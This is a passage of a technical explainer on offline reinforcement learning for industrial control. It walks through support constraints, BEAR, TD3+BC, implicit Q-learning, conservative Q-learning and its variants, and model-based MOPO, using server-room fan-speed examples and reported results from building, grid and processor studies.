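The last row is a support constraint. A policy's support is the set of actions it gives more than a negligible probability. A support constraint forbids actions outside the log's support but lets the controller assign any probabilities to the actions inside it.

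A KL penalty with a very small $\kappa$ would come close to the same result if the algorithm knew the behaviour policy exactly, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate that policy. Suppose the estimate mistakenly gives 40% speed a probability of 0.1%, and the Q-network overvalues that speed by as much as before. The controller would then choose 40% speed about 3% of the time at $\kappa = 0.1$, and almost always at $\kappa = 0.02$. A support constraint avoids this mistake if its threshold for "negligible" is above 0.1%, but too high a threshold would also exclude rare, useful actions.

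Kumar and colleagues built BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to approximate a support constraint. It trains $K$ Q-networks and solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\min_{j=1,\dots,K} Q_j(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{MMD}(\mathcal{D}(s), \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

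Here $\mathcal{D}(s)$ denotes the actions logged in state $s$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups of sampled actions. Its square is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets the controller's actions differ more from the logged ones. Kumar and colleagues used 0.05.

MMD measures support only indirectly. With only four or five samples, it barely reflects how often each action occurs, and Kumar and colleagues found that it then gives roughly the same result as comparing the controller with a uniform distribution over the logged actions. Consistent with this, performance was slightly better with four samples than with ten. They also tried a KL constraint in place of MMD, which worked well in some cases, such as on expert data, but did worse on data from a partly trained controller,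 even after careful tuning.

On those mediocre data, BEAR clearly beat BCQ, which often scored about the same as imitation. On random data, BEAR did well and BCQ did poorly. But BEAR scored far below imitation on some other tasks. In a later comparison, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, list total scores of 0 for BEAR and 154.5 for imitation on simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, and 25.1 and 104.5 on tasks for a robot hand. Kumar and colleagues regard reliable support matching as an unsolved problem when actions have many continuous settings, and actions in a plant with dozens of valves and fans are of this kind.

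### TD3+BC: a squared penalty

BCQ and BEAR need several networks and settings, which an operator has to choose without trying the result on the plant. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an ordinary algorithm work on fixed data. Their method, TD3+BC, adds one term to the objective of TD3's actor:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda\, Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big) - \big(a_i - \pi(s_i)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)| \text{ over the data}}$$

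The sum runs over the $N$ records in the log. The first term favours high Q-values, and the second penalises the squared distance from the logged action. A larger $\alpha$ gives the Q-values more weight relative to imitation. Dividing by the average Q-value stops this balance from depending on the units of the reward. The only other change rescales each state measurement to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

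Fujimoto and Gu used $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout. Values of 2 and 3 gave almost the same results, but 1 and 4 hurt performance on some tasks. On 15 D4RL robot data sets, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, against 595 for imitation and 764 for CQL. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took just over four hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a simple and strong baseline, and a later variant has controlled cooling in a live data centre.

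The default $\alpha$ may suit a plant less well than it suits robots. In the server room, the squared penalty is smallest at the average logged speed, 77%, which never appears in the log. The Q-values should move the controller down towards 70%, but they are close to 100, and a ten-point change in speed alters them by only 0.1. Once they are divided by their average, they have little effect on the controller. If speeds from 0 to 100% are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the usual range for robot actions, $\alpha = 2.5$ moves the controller only from 77% to 76.7%. Reaching 70% would take an $\alpha$ of about 56.

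Subtracting 0.9 from every reward would make the Q-values much smaller without changing which policy is best. The same $\alpha$ of 2.5 would then bring the speed down to about 73%. A plant's reward often has a large constant part, such as the energy the fans use at any permitted speed, so an operator would need to check the penalty's strength instead of copying it from robot experiments.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that controllers trained offline performed unevenly from one episode to the next. They ran each finished controller for ten episodes and compared its worst episode with its average. The gap was small for controllers that had learned by live interaction but large for every offline method they tried, including TD3+BC. They suspect that the offline controllers generalize badly to states missing from the data, but they did not test this. In a cooling plant, a controller with a good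 average score could still allow a few hours of overheating.

### Implicit Q-learning: no untried actions in training

The methods described so far still use the Q-network to value actions that the actor or the generative model proposes, some of which may not be in the log. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced, uses only logged actions in training. The difficulty is finding the value of the best logged action without comparing actions that may not be in the log.

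IQL does this with a second network, $V(s)$, which estimates the value of a state. The network minimizes a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,w\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) \ge V(s) \\ 1-\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) < V(s) \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, and $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. As $\tau$ rises towards 1, the loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best logged action. Statisticians call the result an expectile. The Q-network then fits the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains no action.

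In the server room, the estimated value of the state depends on $\tau$ and on how common the better speed is:

| $\tau$ | 70% speed in 30% of records | 70% speed in 1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 0.7 | 95.0 | 90.2 |
| 0.9 | 97.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.99 | 99.8 | 95.0 |
| Limit at 1 | 100 | 100 |

Using two networks prevents IQL from crediting an action for a lucky outcome. Suppose the fans were at 80% just before the server load happened to drop, and the next few hours went unusually well. An expectile taken directly over the training targets would give that record too much weight. IQL first trains the Q-network to average over the outcomes that followed 80% speed in that state, and only then applies the expectile across actions.

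A $\tau$ close to 1 approximates the maximum better but makes training harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking and running robots and 0.9 for a four-legged robot in a maze. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and resisting noise in a finite sample.

After learning the values, IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation, weighting each logged action in proportion to $e^{b\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. With $b = 0$, this is plain imitation, and a larger $b$ concentrates the policy on the actions with the highest values. The resulting action probabilities have the same form as those under the KL penalty, with $b$ equal to $1/\kappa$. At $b = 10$, the server-room controller would run at 70% speed 54% of the time. IQL keeps untried actions out of its Q-values, but its policy is still tied to how often each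 action appears in the log, an implicit constraint that Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge.

They compared total scores on two groups of D4RL data sets:

| Data sets | Imitation | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (9 sets) | 466.7 | 677.4 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 sets) | 100.2 | 163.8 | 303.6 | 378.0 |

The three offline methods score similarly on the first group, which includes many nearly optimal runs. The data for the larger mazes include few or no such runs, so a controller has to join pieces of different runs. In the largest mazes, TD3+BC scored close to zero, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. A plant log with no well-run days would be more like the maze data, but these results don't show that the methods would rank the same way on it.

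### Tests on buildings and a power grid

Liu and co-authors added a KL penalty to BCQ in a building study cited by Wang and colleagues. *B2RL* (2022), an open data set for training building controllers offline, allows a direct comparison of imitation, BCQ and TD3+BC. The table shows its scores for controllers trained on logs of different quality in three climates. Higher scores are better, and CQL scored 100 on every expert log.

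| Climate and log | Imitation | BCQ | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, expert | −89.2 | −32.0 | 99.7 |
| Hot, medium | −12.6 | 13.4 | −49.6 |
| Hot, random | −26.7 | 69.2 | −45.7 |
| Mixed, expert | −95.5 | −6.2 | 94.7 |
| Mixed, medium | −103.4 | 64.5 | 36.2 |
| Mixed, random | −27.8 | −65.3 | −13.7 |
| Cool, expert | 27.8 | −29.8 | 81.1 |
| Cool, medium | 10.5 | 70.2 | −50.0 |

TD3+BC did well on expert logs and badly on most others, as expected of a method that stays near the average logged action. BCQ showed nearly the opposite pattern, which conflicts with its good results on expert data in the robot experiments. Imitation's low scores on the hot and mixed expert logs are even stranger, because a good copy of an expert should perform about as well as the expert. Small errors that build up over time or a fault in the set-up could explain this. Because these results are only weak evidence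 for preferring any one constraint, they support testing several on a building.

*Batch-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Distribution Network Reconfiguration* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied a KL penalty to a controller for the switches in a distribution network, the part of the power grid that delivers power to customers. Opening one switch and closing another reroutes the power and can reduce line losses. Each hour, the controller could swap one pair of switches in this way or leave them all unchanged. Its reward was the negative of the cost of line losses and switching, minus a penalty for voltages outside the limits.

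The number of possible switch arrangements makes this a hard test of learning from logs. The smallest of the four test networks has 190 valid arrangements, the second about 51,000, the third 22.6 billion and the largest 3.9 quadrillion. The training data covered 52 weeks, or 8,736 hourly records, so it can include at most one in 2.6 million of the third network's arrangements.

Gao and colleagues trained a generative model to estimate the behaviour policy, then trained a version of SAC whose reward is reduced by a weighted KL divergence between the new policy and that estimate. The weight sets how closely the new policy follows the old one. A separate rule gave zero probability to any swap that would cut off customers or create a loop in the network. This rule protects the grid even where the KL penalty is weak, but it works only because engineers can state the requirement exactly.

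The demand came from the smart meters of about 1,000 Irish customers, and the solar output came from sites in southern California. Gao and colleagues could not obtain real switch histories, so they simulated them by combining three kinds of operation:

- a conventional optimizer whose figures for the power lines were wrong by 10%
- periods in which the arrangement stayed fixed
- random changes to other valid arrangements, representing repairs after faults

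They report that their controller improved on the policy that produced the logs and had much lower operating costs than SAC and DQN (deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that scores every available action). SAC and DQN have no protection against extrapolation error, so the comparison supports using a constraint but does not show that a KL penalty is the best one. The test covered only the week after the training year. The simulated histories may also have been more helpful than real ones, because a utility that rarely changes its switches would have few records of what other arrangements do.

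### What closeness costs

Logs from a PID loop limit improvement even more severely than logs from a utility that rarely moves its switches. The loop gives one response to each set of readings, so an exact support constraint would force the new controller to copy the loop. The new controller can improve only by treating similar states as the same state. If the fans ran at 70% once and at 80% another time with nearly the same load and temperatures, the controller can learn to prefer 70%.

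In the server room, always choosing 70% would cut average fan power by about 25%, from 23.1 to 17.2 kW. A speed of 60% would need only 10.8 kW, but a controller limited to logged speeds could never find out whether it was safe. A looser constraint might let the controller choose 60%, but it would also make 40% easier to choose. The log has no data on either speed, so the algorithm cannot use it to determine how low a speed is safe. Small, safe variations in the logged settings would help, which fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that some poor decisions in a log improve training.

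Staying close to the log can also preserve the old controller's mistakes. Suppose that during a six-hour cooling failure the operators left the fans at 70% and the servers overheated. The logged rewards are low, so the Q-value of 70% speed in that state will be low too. But 70% is the only action logged there, so BCQ's generative model will mostly produce 70% again, and the squared penalty in TD3+BC will pull the controller towards it, although full speed might have kept the servers cool.

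The same constraint strength $\alpha$ applies to the whole plant in mild weather, when the old control loop may have worked well, and in a heat wave, when it may have worked badly. Relaxing the constraint enough to correct the loop's behavior in a heat wave also permits larger departures from it in mild weather. Kumar and colleagues add that constraints on actions can be too restrictive when several policies produced the log, as happens in a plant where each shift of operators has its own habits. They suggest constraining which states the controller reaches instead, but leave the design of such a method to future work.

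## Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) corrects the Q-values themselves, whereas most behaviour constraints only limit the actions a controller may choose. Under TD3+BC, for example, the Q-network can still assign a higher value to an untried fan speed of 40% than to 70%, and only the penalty on distance from the logged actions keeps the controller away from 40%. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) adds two terms to the training loss. One lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours, and the other raises those of logged actions. Once 40% no longer has the highest Q-value, the controller can simply choose the action that does. CQL needs no model of the behaviour policy, and adding it to a standard algorithm takes about 20 lines of code.

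### The loss, term by term

The first term is the ordinary Bellman error, the squared distance between each Q-value and its training target:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The Bellman error term applies only to logged actions. In the server room, it determines the values of the 70% and 80% settings, but the network has to extrapolate the value of the 40% setting because the log doesn't include it.

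The second term is $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)]$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over actions. Minimizing this term lowers the Q-values of the actions that $\mu$ makes likely, so $\mu$ should favour actions with high estimates, which a controller would pick. A larger $\alpha$ makes the Q-values more pessimistic, whereas a larger $\alpha$ in TD3+BC lets the policy move further from the logged actions.

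These two terms alone push the estimates down too far, as Levine and colleagues note. Any logged action that $\mu$ makes likely loses value too, however many records support it. The third term, $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]$, compensates by raising the values of logged actions. Writing $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the logged frequency of each action, the full loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

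It remains to choose $\mu$. Kumar and colleagues take the probabilities that maximize the average Q-value plus the entropy, a measure of how evenly $\mu$ spreads over the actions. The solution makes $\mu(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting it gives the form most people use:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

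The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. If the estimated Q-values for the actions 40%, 70% and 80% are 100.3, 100 and 99.9, it is about 101.2. If the estimate for 40% rises to 110, it is almost exactly 110. Minimizing it therefore mainly lowers the largest Q-value in each state.

An algorithm can compute the sum exactly when there are only a few discrete actions. For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues estimate it in each state from 10 random actions and 10 from the current policy. Twenty samples cover little of the action space of a plant with dozens of valves and fans, so the estimate becomes noisy. A variant that bases $\mu$ on the previous policy trained more steadily on a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

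### One update with three fan speeds

The effect of the loss is easiest to see when a table holds a separate Q-value for every state and action, so that changing one leaves the others alone. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the new value:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = y_k(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose, for this example only, that 60% of the records in the server room's log are at 70% fan speed, 39% are at 80% and 1% are at 40%. The records at 40% come from a few cold mornings when a technician briefly slowed the fans. They look good, so $\mu$ assigns a probability of 0.9 to 40% speed and divides the rest between the other two speeds.

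| Fan speed | Logged frequency $\beta$ | Penalised probability $\mu$ | $\mu/\beta - 1$ | Change to the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.06 | −0.90 | up by 0.90α |
| 80% | 0.39 | 0.04 | −0.90 | up by 0.90α |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.90 | 89 | down by 89α |

An $\alpha$ of 0.01 would lower the estimate for the 40% action by 0.89 and raise the other two by 0.009. This more than offsets the false advantage of 0.3 that 40% had in the earlier example. The changes cancel when weighted by logged frequency, so the average value of the logged behaviour stays the same. As the estimate for 40% falls, a $\mu$ that follows the Q-values gives that speed less probability. The penalty then shrinks, reaching zero when $\mu$ matches the logged frequency.

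If the log had no record at 40%, the formula would divide by zero. The Bellman error would not constrain that value, so the penalty could lower it without limit. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming that every action appears at least once in every logged state, which no plant log satisfies. In practice, a neural network limits the fall because it cannot change the value of 40% without also changing the values of nearby settings, so at some point a further fall would spoil the fit at 70% and 80%.

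### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL underestimates values if $\alpha$ is large enough. Without the raising term, and provided $\mu$ favours only actions in the log, every Q-value in a logged state ends up at or below its true value with high probability. With the raising term, and with $\mu$ equal to the policy $\pi$ under evaluation, the guarantee covers only the policy's average value in each logged state:

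$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{\pi}(s) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t D(s_t)\Big] + \text{sampling error}, \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The sum starts from state $s$. $D(s)$ is zero if the policy matches the logged action frequencies and positive otherwise. In the server room's usual log, 70% speed makes up 30% of records, so a policy that always runs at 70% has a $D$ of 2.33. At a discount of 0.99, CQL then underestimates the policy's value by $233\alpha$, or 2.3 out of 100 for an $\alpha$ of 0.01. If 70% speed made up only 1% of the log, $D$ would be 99 and the same $\alpha$ would lower the estimate by 99. CQL has no explicit behaviour constraint, but its penalty still depends on how often the log contains each action.

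The sampling error from the finite log shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a longer log needs a smaller $\alpha$. With perfect knowledge of the plant, any positive $\alpha$ would be enough. Individual Q-values can still be too high, as the small rises for 70% and 80% in the table illustrate. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound is guaranteed for every possible policy only if the raising term uses the logged frequencies.

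The bound still holds as the policy improves, provided the policy changes slowly, so the robot experiments used an actor learning rate about a tenth of the critic's. A large enough $\alpha$ also makes the estimated gap in value between logged and penalised actions wider than the true gap, which leaves a margin for the network's errors. With high probability, the resulting policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most an amount that grows where records are few and where the policy departs from the log.

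The proofs for tabular Q-functions extend to linear models and, under simplifying assumptions, to neural networks. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work, but they checked the bound in simulation. The table shows the average value each method predicted for its own policy minus the policy's actual return, on three data sets from the hopping robot.

| Data | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 Q-networks | BEAR |
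|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately skilled and expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Moderately skilled | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two forms of CQL gave estimates below the true value, and the raising term brought the estimate much closer to it. Kumar and colleagues also compared the estimated values of the best of several random actions and the logged action in each state. On expert data, BEAR's network gave the random action a higher value, by a margin that grew during training, and the controller eventually got worse. CQL's network generally gave the logged action a higher value.

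All of these guarantees apply only to states in the data. Both added terms draw their states from the log, so neither directly adjusts a Q-value at a server load of 800 kW. The network extrapolates its values there from what it learned at 400 to 600 kW, and the theorems do not establish whether those values are too high or too low.

### Too small and too large an α

The log-sum-exp loss makes it possible to calculate how $\alpha$ affects the choice between two well-documented speeds. Take the usual log, with 30% of records at 70% speed and 70% at 80%, and assume that the penalty has already pushed 40% out of contention. The true advantage of 70% speed is 0.1. A table of Q-values trained with CQL would show the following advantage instead:

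| $\alpha$ | Estimated advantage of 70% over 80% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 1 | −0.39 |
| 5 | −0.69 |

Above an $\alpha$ of about 0.105, the controller prefers 80% because that action is more common in the log. As $\alpha$ grows further, the Q-values come to depend almost entirely on the logged frequencies, and the controller repeats the most common action.

The critical value depends on the units of the reward. If the reward were the negative of fan power in kilowatts, the advantage of 70% would be 8.4 instead of 0.1, and the order would reverse only when $\alpha$ reached about 8.8. An $\alpha$ of 5, the fixed value that Kumar and colleagues tried on robots, would therefore reverse the order with the original units but not with kilowatts.

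If $\alpha$ is too small, the original problem remains. Suppose the network can only fit a straight line to the values of 40%, 70% and 80%, as in the earlier example. Below an $\alpha$ of about 0.015, the line still rises towards 40% and the controller still chooses it. Above that, the line rises towards 80% and the controller chooses 80%. No $\alpha$ makes it choose 70%, because a straight line cannot peak in the middle. A real network can fit a curve, but the penalty must still overcome the misleading slope without erasing the true difference of 0.1.

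Kumar and colleagues also let the algorithm adjust $\alpha$. The operator sets a budget for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average value of the logged actions. Training raises $\alpha$ when the difference exceeds the budget and reduces it towards zero otherwise. This version did better than a fixed $\alpha$ of 5 on the walking and running robots, and much better in the mazes. Their budgets were 10 for the walking and running robots and 5 for the robot hand and the kitchen tasks. In the server room, with estimates of 100.3, 100 and 99.9, the difference is about 1.25, so either budget would switch the penalty off and leave 40% with the highest estimate.

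In their experiments on Atari video games, Kumar and colleagues used a smaller $\alpha$ for larger datasets, in line with the theory. They set $\alpha$ to 4 with 1% of the available data, 1 with 10% and 0.5 with 20%.

CQL's largest gains over behaviour constraints came on logs produced by several policies. On data that combined random and expert operation of a walking robot, it scored 91.1, while none of the five other methods scored above 3. A plant log in which operators, a rule set and a PID loop took turns may resemble such data. However, when *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated the test on walking and running robots, CQL's score fell as the share of random data grew. A penalty based on logged frequency would have this effect, since the expert's actions become rarer in the log and are penalised more heavily.

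### Voltage control in a microgrid

Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation*, compared CQL with BCQ in a simulation of the IEEE 33-bus system, a standard model of a distribution network with 33 connection points. They added solar panels at some of these points. Every three minutes, the controller set how much reactive power each solar inverter supplied or absorbed. Reactive power raises or lowers the local voltage without delivering net energy. The reward penalised voltage deviations and, with a tenth of the weight, reactive power use. Demand followed three years of records from 232 Portuguese consumers, and the solar output data came from the Belgian grid operator Elia.

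They made three logs of 200,000 steps, each equivalent to nearly 14 months of operation:

- Expert, from a well-trained DDPG controller, with an average return of −5.7 per episode
- Medium, from the same controller with 5% random noise on its actions, with an average return of −15.8
- Poor, from random actions, with an average return of −85.4

The main measure was the share of time that every connection point stayed within 5% of its target voltage. CQL did better than BCQ on all three logs, clearly on Medium and slightly on Expert, where both methods did well. Yang and Zhu present the results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

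The comparison between CQL and BCQ is also less direct than it looks, because CQL in the study's pseudocode keeps BCQ's generative model, ten candidate actions and adjustment network, and adds the log-sum-exp penalty. If the code matches the pseudocode, the experiment usefully shows that the penalty improved BCQ, but it doesn't compare two separate methods. The penalty's weight corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1 in the loss above. The expert's average reward was only −0.024 a step, so the penalty probably outweighed most real differences between actions. That does little harm on an expert log, where the common actions are good, and it may do little harm on the Poor log, because random operation has no most common action to favour. A real utility's log would be neither expert nor random. The study also has no comparison with the voltage controls that utilities already use.

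### Power control on a live processor

CQL has also run on real hardware. Raj, Perarnau and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency*, trained a controller to set the power cap of a server with two 24-core Intel processors. Lowering the cap saves energy and only slightly slows programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, but it has a larger effect on programs that depend on the processor's speed. The controller had to distinguish between these programs using five measurements: the program's rate of progress, the power drawn, and three hardware indicators of how busy the processor was. Once a second, it chose one of 16 caps between 78 and 165 watts.

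Raj and colleagues built the training log by running six benchmark programs under randomly chosen caps, which gave 1,291 data points, or about 22 minutes of operation. They made sure all 16 caps appeared because they believe CQL cannot extrapolate to actions missing from its training data. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the discount factor to 0.9, then tested the controller on the live server with the same six programs and six new ones.

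Compared with the highest cap, it cut energy use by about 20% and lengthened run times by about 7.5% on average. The table compares some of the results with those of a fixed minimum cap, using the same baseline.

| Program | Lowest cap: run time | Lowest cap: energy | CQL: run time | CQL: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM TRIAD (memory-bound, in training) | +10.9% | −24.0% | +12.6% | −32.9% |
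| NPB-EP (compute-bound, in training) | +16.4% | −12.9% | +1.5% | −5.9% |
| STREAM ADD (memory-bound, new) | +11.1% | −25.6% | +13.8% | −33.7% |
| NPB-CG (memory-intensive, new) | +8.9% | −8.6% | −0.8% | −1.4% |
| NPB-BT (compute-intensive, new) | +20.7% | −15.5% | +6.4% | −8.3% |

The controller learned to distinguish the programs. It accepted a slowdown on the STREAM programs, where the energy saving was large, and kept NPB-EP near full speed. But a fixed low cap would have achieved most of the saving on the STREAM programs. CQL's extra saving there is puzzling because it could not set a cap below the minimum. The energy use of the fixed-cap runs varied by about 15%.

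Energy savings were slightly higher on average for the six new programs than for the six in training. But four of the new programs were versions of STREAM, which was already in the training log. Savings on the other two, NPB-CG and NPB-BT, were only 1.4% and 8.3%, and Raj and colleagues suspect that the training set lacked programs like them.

The processor is an easier case than a cooling plant in one important respect, because a badly chosen cap only delays a program. The researchers could therefore try every action at random. With every action in the log, extrapolation error was less likely to arise. The comparisons with fixed caps, feedback controllers and frequency governors do not isolate the effect of the conservative penalty. Raj and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 0.3 for larger data sets, whereas the theory and the Atari experiments suggest reducing it as the data set grows.

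### Variants of CQL

Several later methods try to keep CQL's protection while reducing its underestimation. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* caps the divergence $D(s)$ at a threshold, so a policy that departs further from the log is penalized more only up to that point. In the server room, a threshold of 2 would assign the same divergence to a policy that always chose an action logged 1% of the time and one that always chose an action logged 30% of the time. Without the cap, the first policy's divergence would be more than 40 times as large.

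Other variants limit how far the penalty can lower a value. Mildly conservative Q-learning trains each untried action towards the best value among actions generated by a model of the log. Calibrated Q-learning stops lowering a value once it reaches the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. For 40% fan speed, the mild version would aim at or just below 100, the value of running at 70%, and the calibrated version would stop at 93, the value of the old mixture of speeds. Both figures are far too high for a speed that overheats the room, but they still keep 40% ranked below 70%. The mild version leaves very little margin, so a small error could reverse that ranking. Calibration matters most for a controller that will continue learning on the live plant. If its offline estimates are far too low, the first mediocre action it tries will score higher than all of them, and the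 controller may abandon a good policy.

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the restriction to logged states. They argue that CQL overestimates values in states that differ slightly from logged ones, such as those a noisy sensor would report. Their method adds small random errors to logged states. A second network then estimates which action would take the plant from the altered state to the next logged state, and training raises that action's value. If the altered state has the server room half a degree warmer than it was, training favours the fan speed most likely to bring the temperature back to its recorded course.

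Jiang and colleagues report a score of 101.2 on replay data from the hopping robot, against 48.6 for CQL, and 87.8 against 26.7 on similar data from the walking robot. On the running robot, the difference was only 48.5 against 46.2. The CQL scores were published in 2020, so newer code may account for part of the difference. The added errors are also small by design, so they prepare a controller for a reading of 510 kW that should have been 500, but not for a load of 800 kW.

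In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) change the actions used in training instead of penalising their values. They train two Q-networks and use the lower of the two values as a cautious estimate. They then shift the policy's action in the direction that raises this estimate fastest, and use the shifted action in the training targets. The permitted shift shrinks to zero during training because, they argue, less pessimism is necessary as the policy improves. The method is added to other algorithms, and they report that it improved TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL, whose policy is a diffusion model, on the D4RL robot data.

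The shift is meant to favour actions on which the networks agree, but it also favours actions with a higher average estimate. Suppose both networks rate 70% fan speed at 1.0, but their extrapolated ratings for 40% are 1.3 and 1.2. The cautious estimate is then 1.0 at 70% and 1.2 at 40%, so the shift would be towards the slower speed, even though the networks disagree more there. Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different errors, and two networks trained on the same narrow log may well make the same error.

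## Learned plant models with a penalty for uncertainty

CQL and behaviour-constrained methods learn Q-values directly from the log, while model-based methods first fit a network that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. They then train the controller inside this learned plant model as if it were a simulator. The controller can try a 40% fan speed there without overheating any servers. But the log contains no data at 40%, so the model's prediction can be as wrong as the Q-network's. Most of these methods therefore reduce the reward wherever the model's predictions seem uncertain.

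### Training inside the model

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization), train a controller as follows:

1. Fit several networks to the log, each from different random starting weights. Every network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and the reward. Together they form an ensemble.
2. Start from a logged state and let the current policy act in the model for a few steps. Such a simulated run is called a rollout. Rollouts are short because each prediction builds on the errors of the last.
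3. Mix the simulated steps with the logged records, train the policy on the mixture with SAC, and return to step 2.

Yu and colleagues suggest several reasons this might work better than learning Q-values alone. Every record helps train the model, even if the reward hardly varies. The model also learns from measured next states instead of bootstrapped estimates, and ensembles measure uncertainty better for these predictions than for Q-values. Even without a penalty, the procedure scored 47.3 on mixed data from the running robot, against −2.4 for SAC alone. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) also found in *MOReL* that a plain learned model could match BCQ and BEAR. But on three of their four robots, performance fell after a few hundred updates, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors.

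If engineers know the reward formula, a plant model has the further advantage that it can predict deductions that never appear in the logs. Suppose the air in the server room settles at 22°C with the fans at 80% and at 23°C with the fans at 70%. A model that continues this trend predicts 26°C at 40%, and the formula then applies the deduction for exceeding 25°C. This protection depends on the extrapolation being accurate. If the logged temperatures were 22.5°C and 23°C, a straight line would give 24.5°C at 40%, and the formula would apply no deduction even if the real room would exceed 25°C.

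### MOPO: subtracting a penalty

MOPO trains the policy on a penalised reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The justification starts from the gap between a policy's return in the model, $\hat\eta(\pi)$, and its return in the real plant, $\eta(\pi)$:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}\big[G(s,a)\big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{plant}}[V^\pi(s')]$$

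$V^\pi$ is the policy's true value in each state, and $\bar{\mathbb{E}}$ is a discounted sum over the policy's simulated run. At each step, the model's error $G$ is the difference between the value of the next state it predicts and the value of the real one. $V^\pi$ is unknown, but if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, no value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. If $u$ is at least as large as the distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, then $G$ is at most $u\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the real return. CQL also gives a lower bound, but MOPO's bound covers any state that the simulated runs reach, including states missing from the log.

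Yu and colleagues then show that the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

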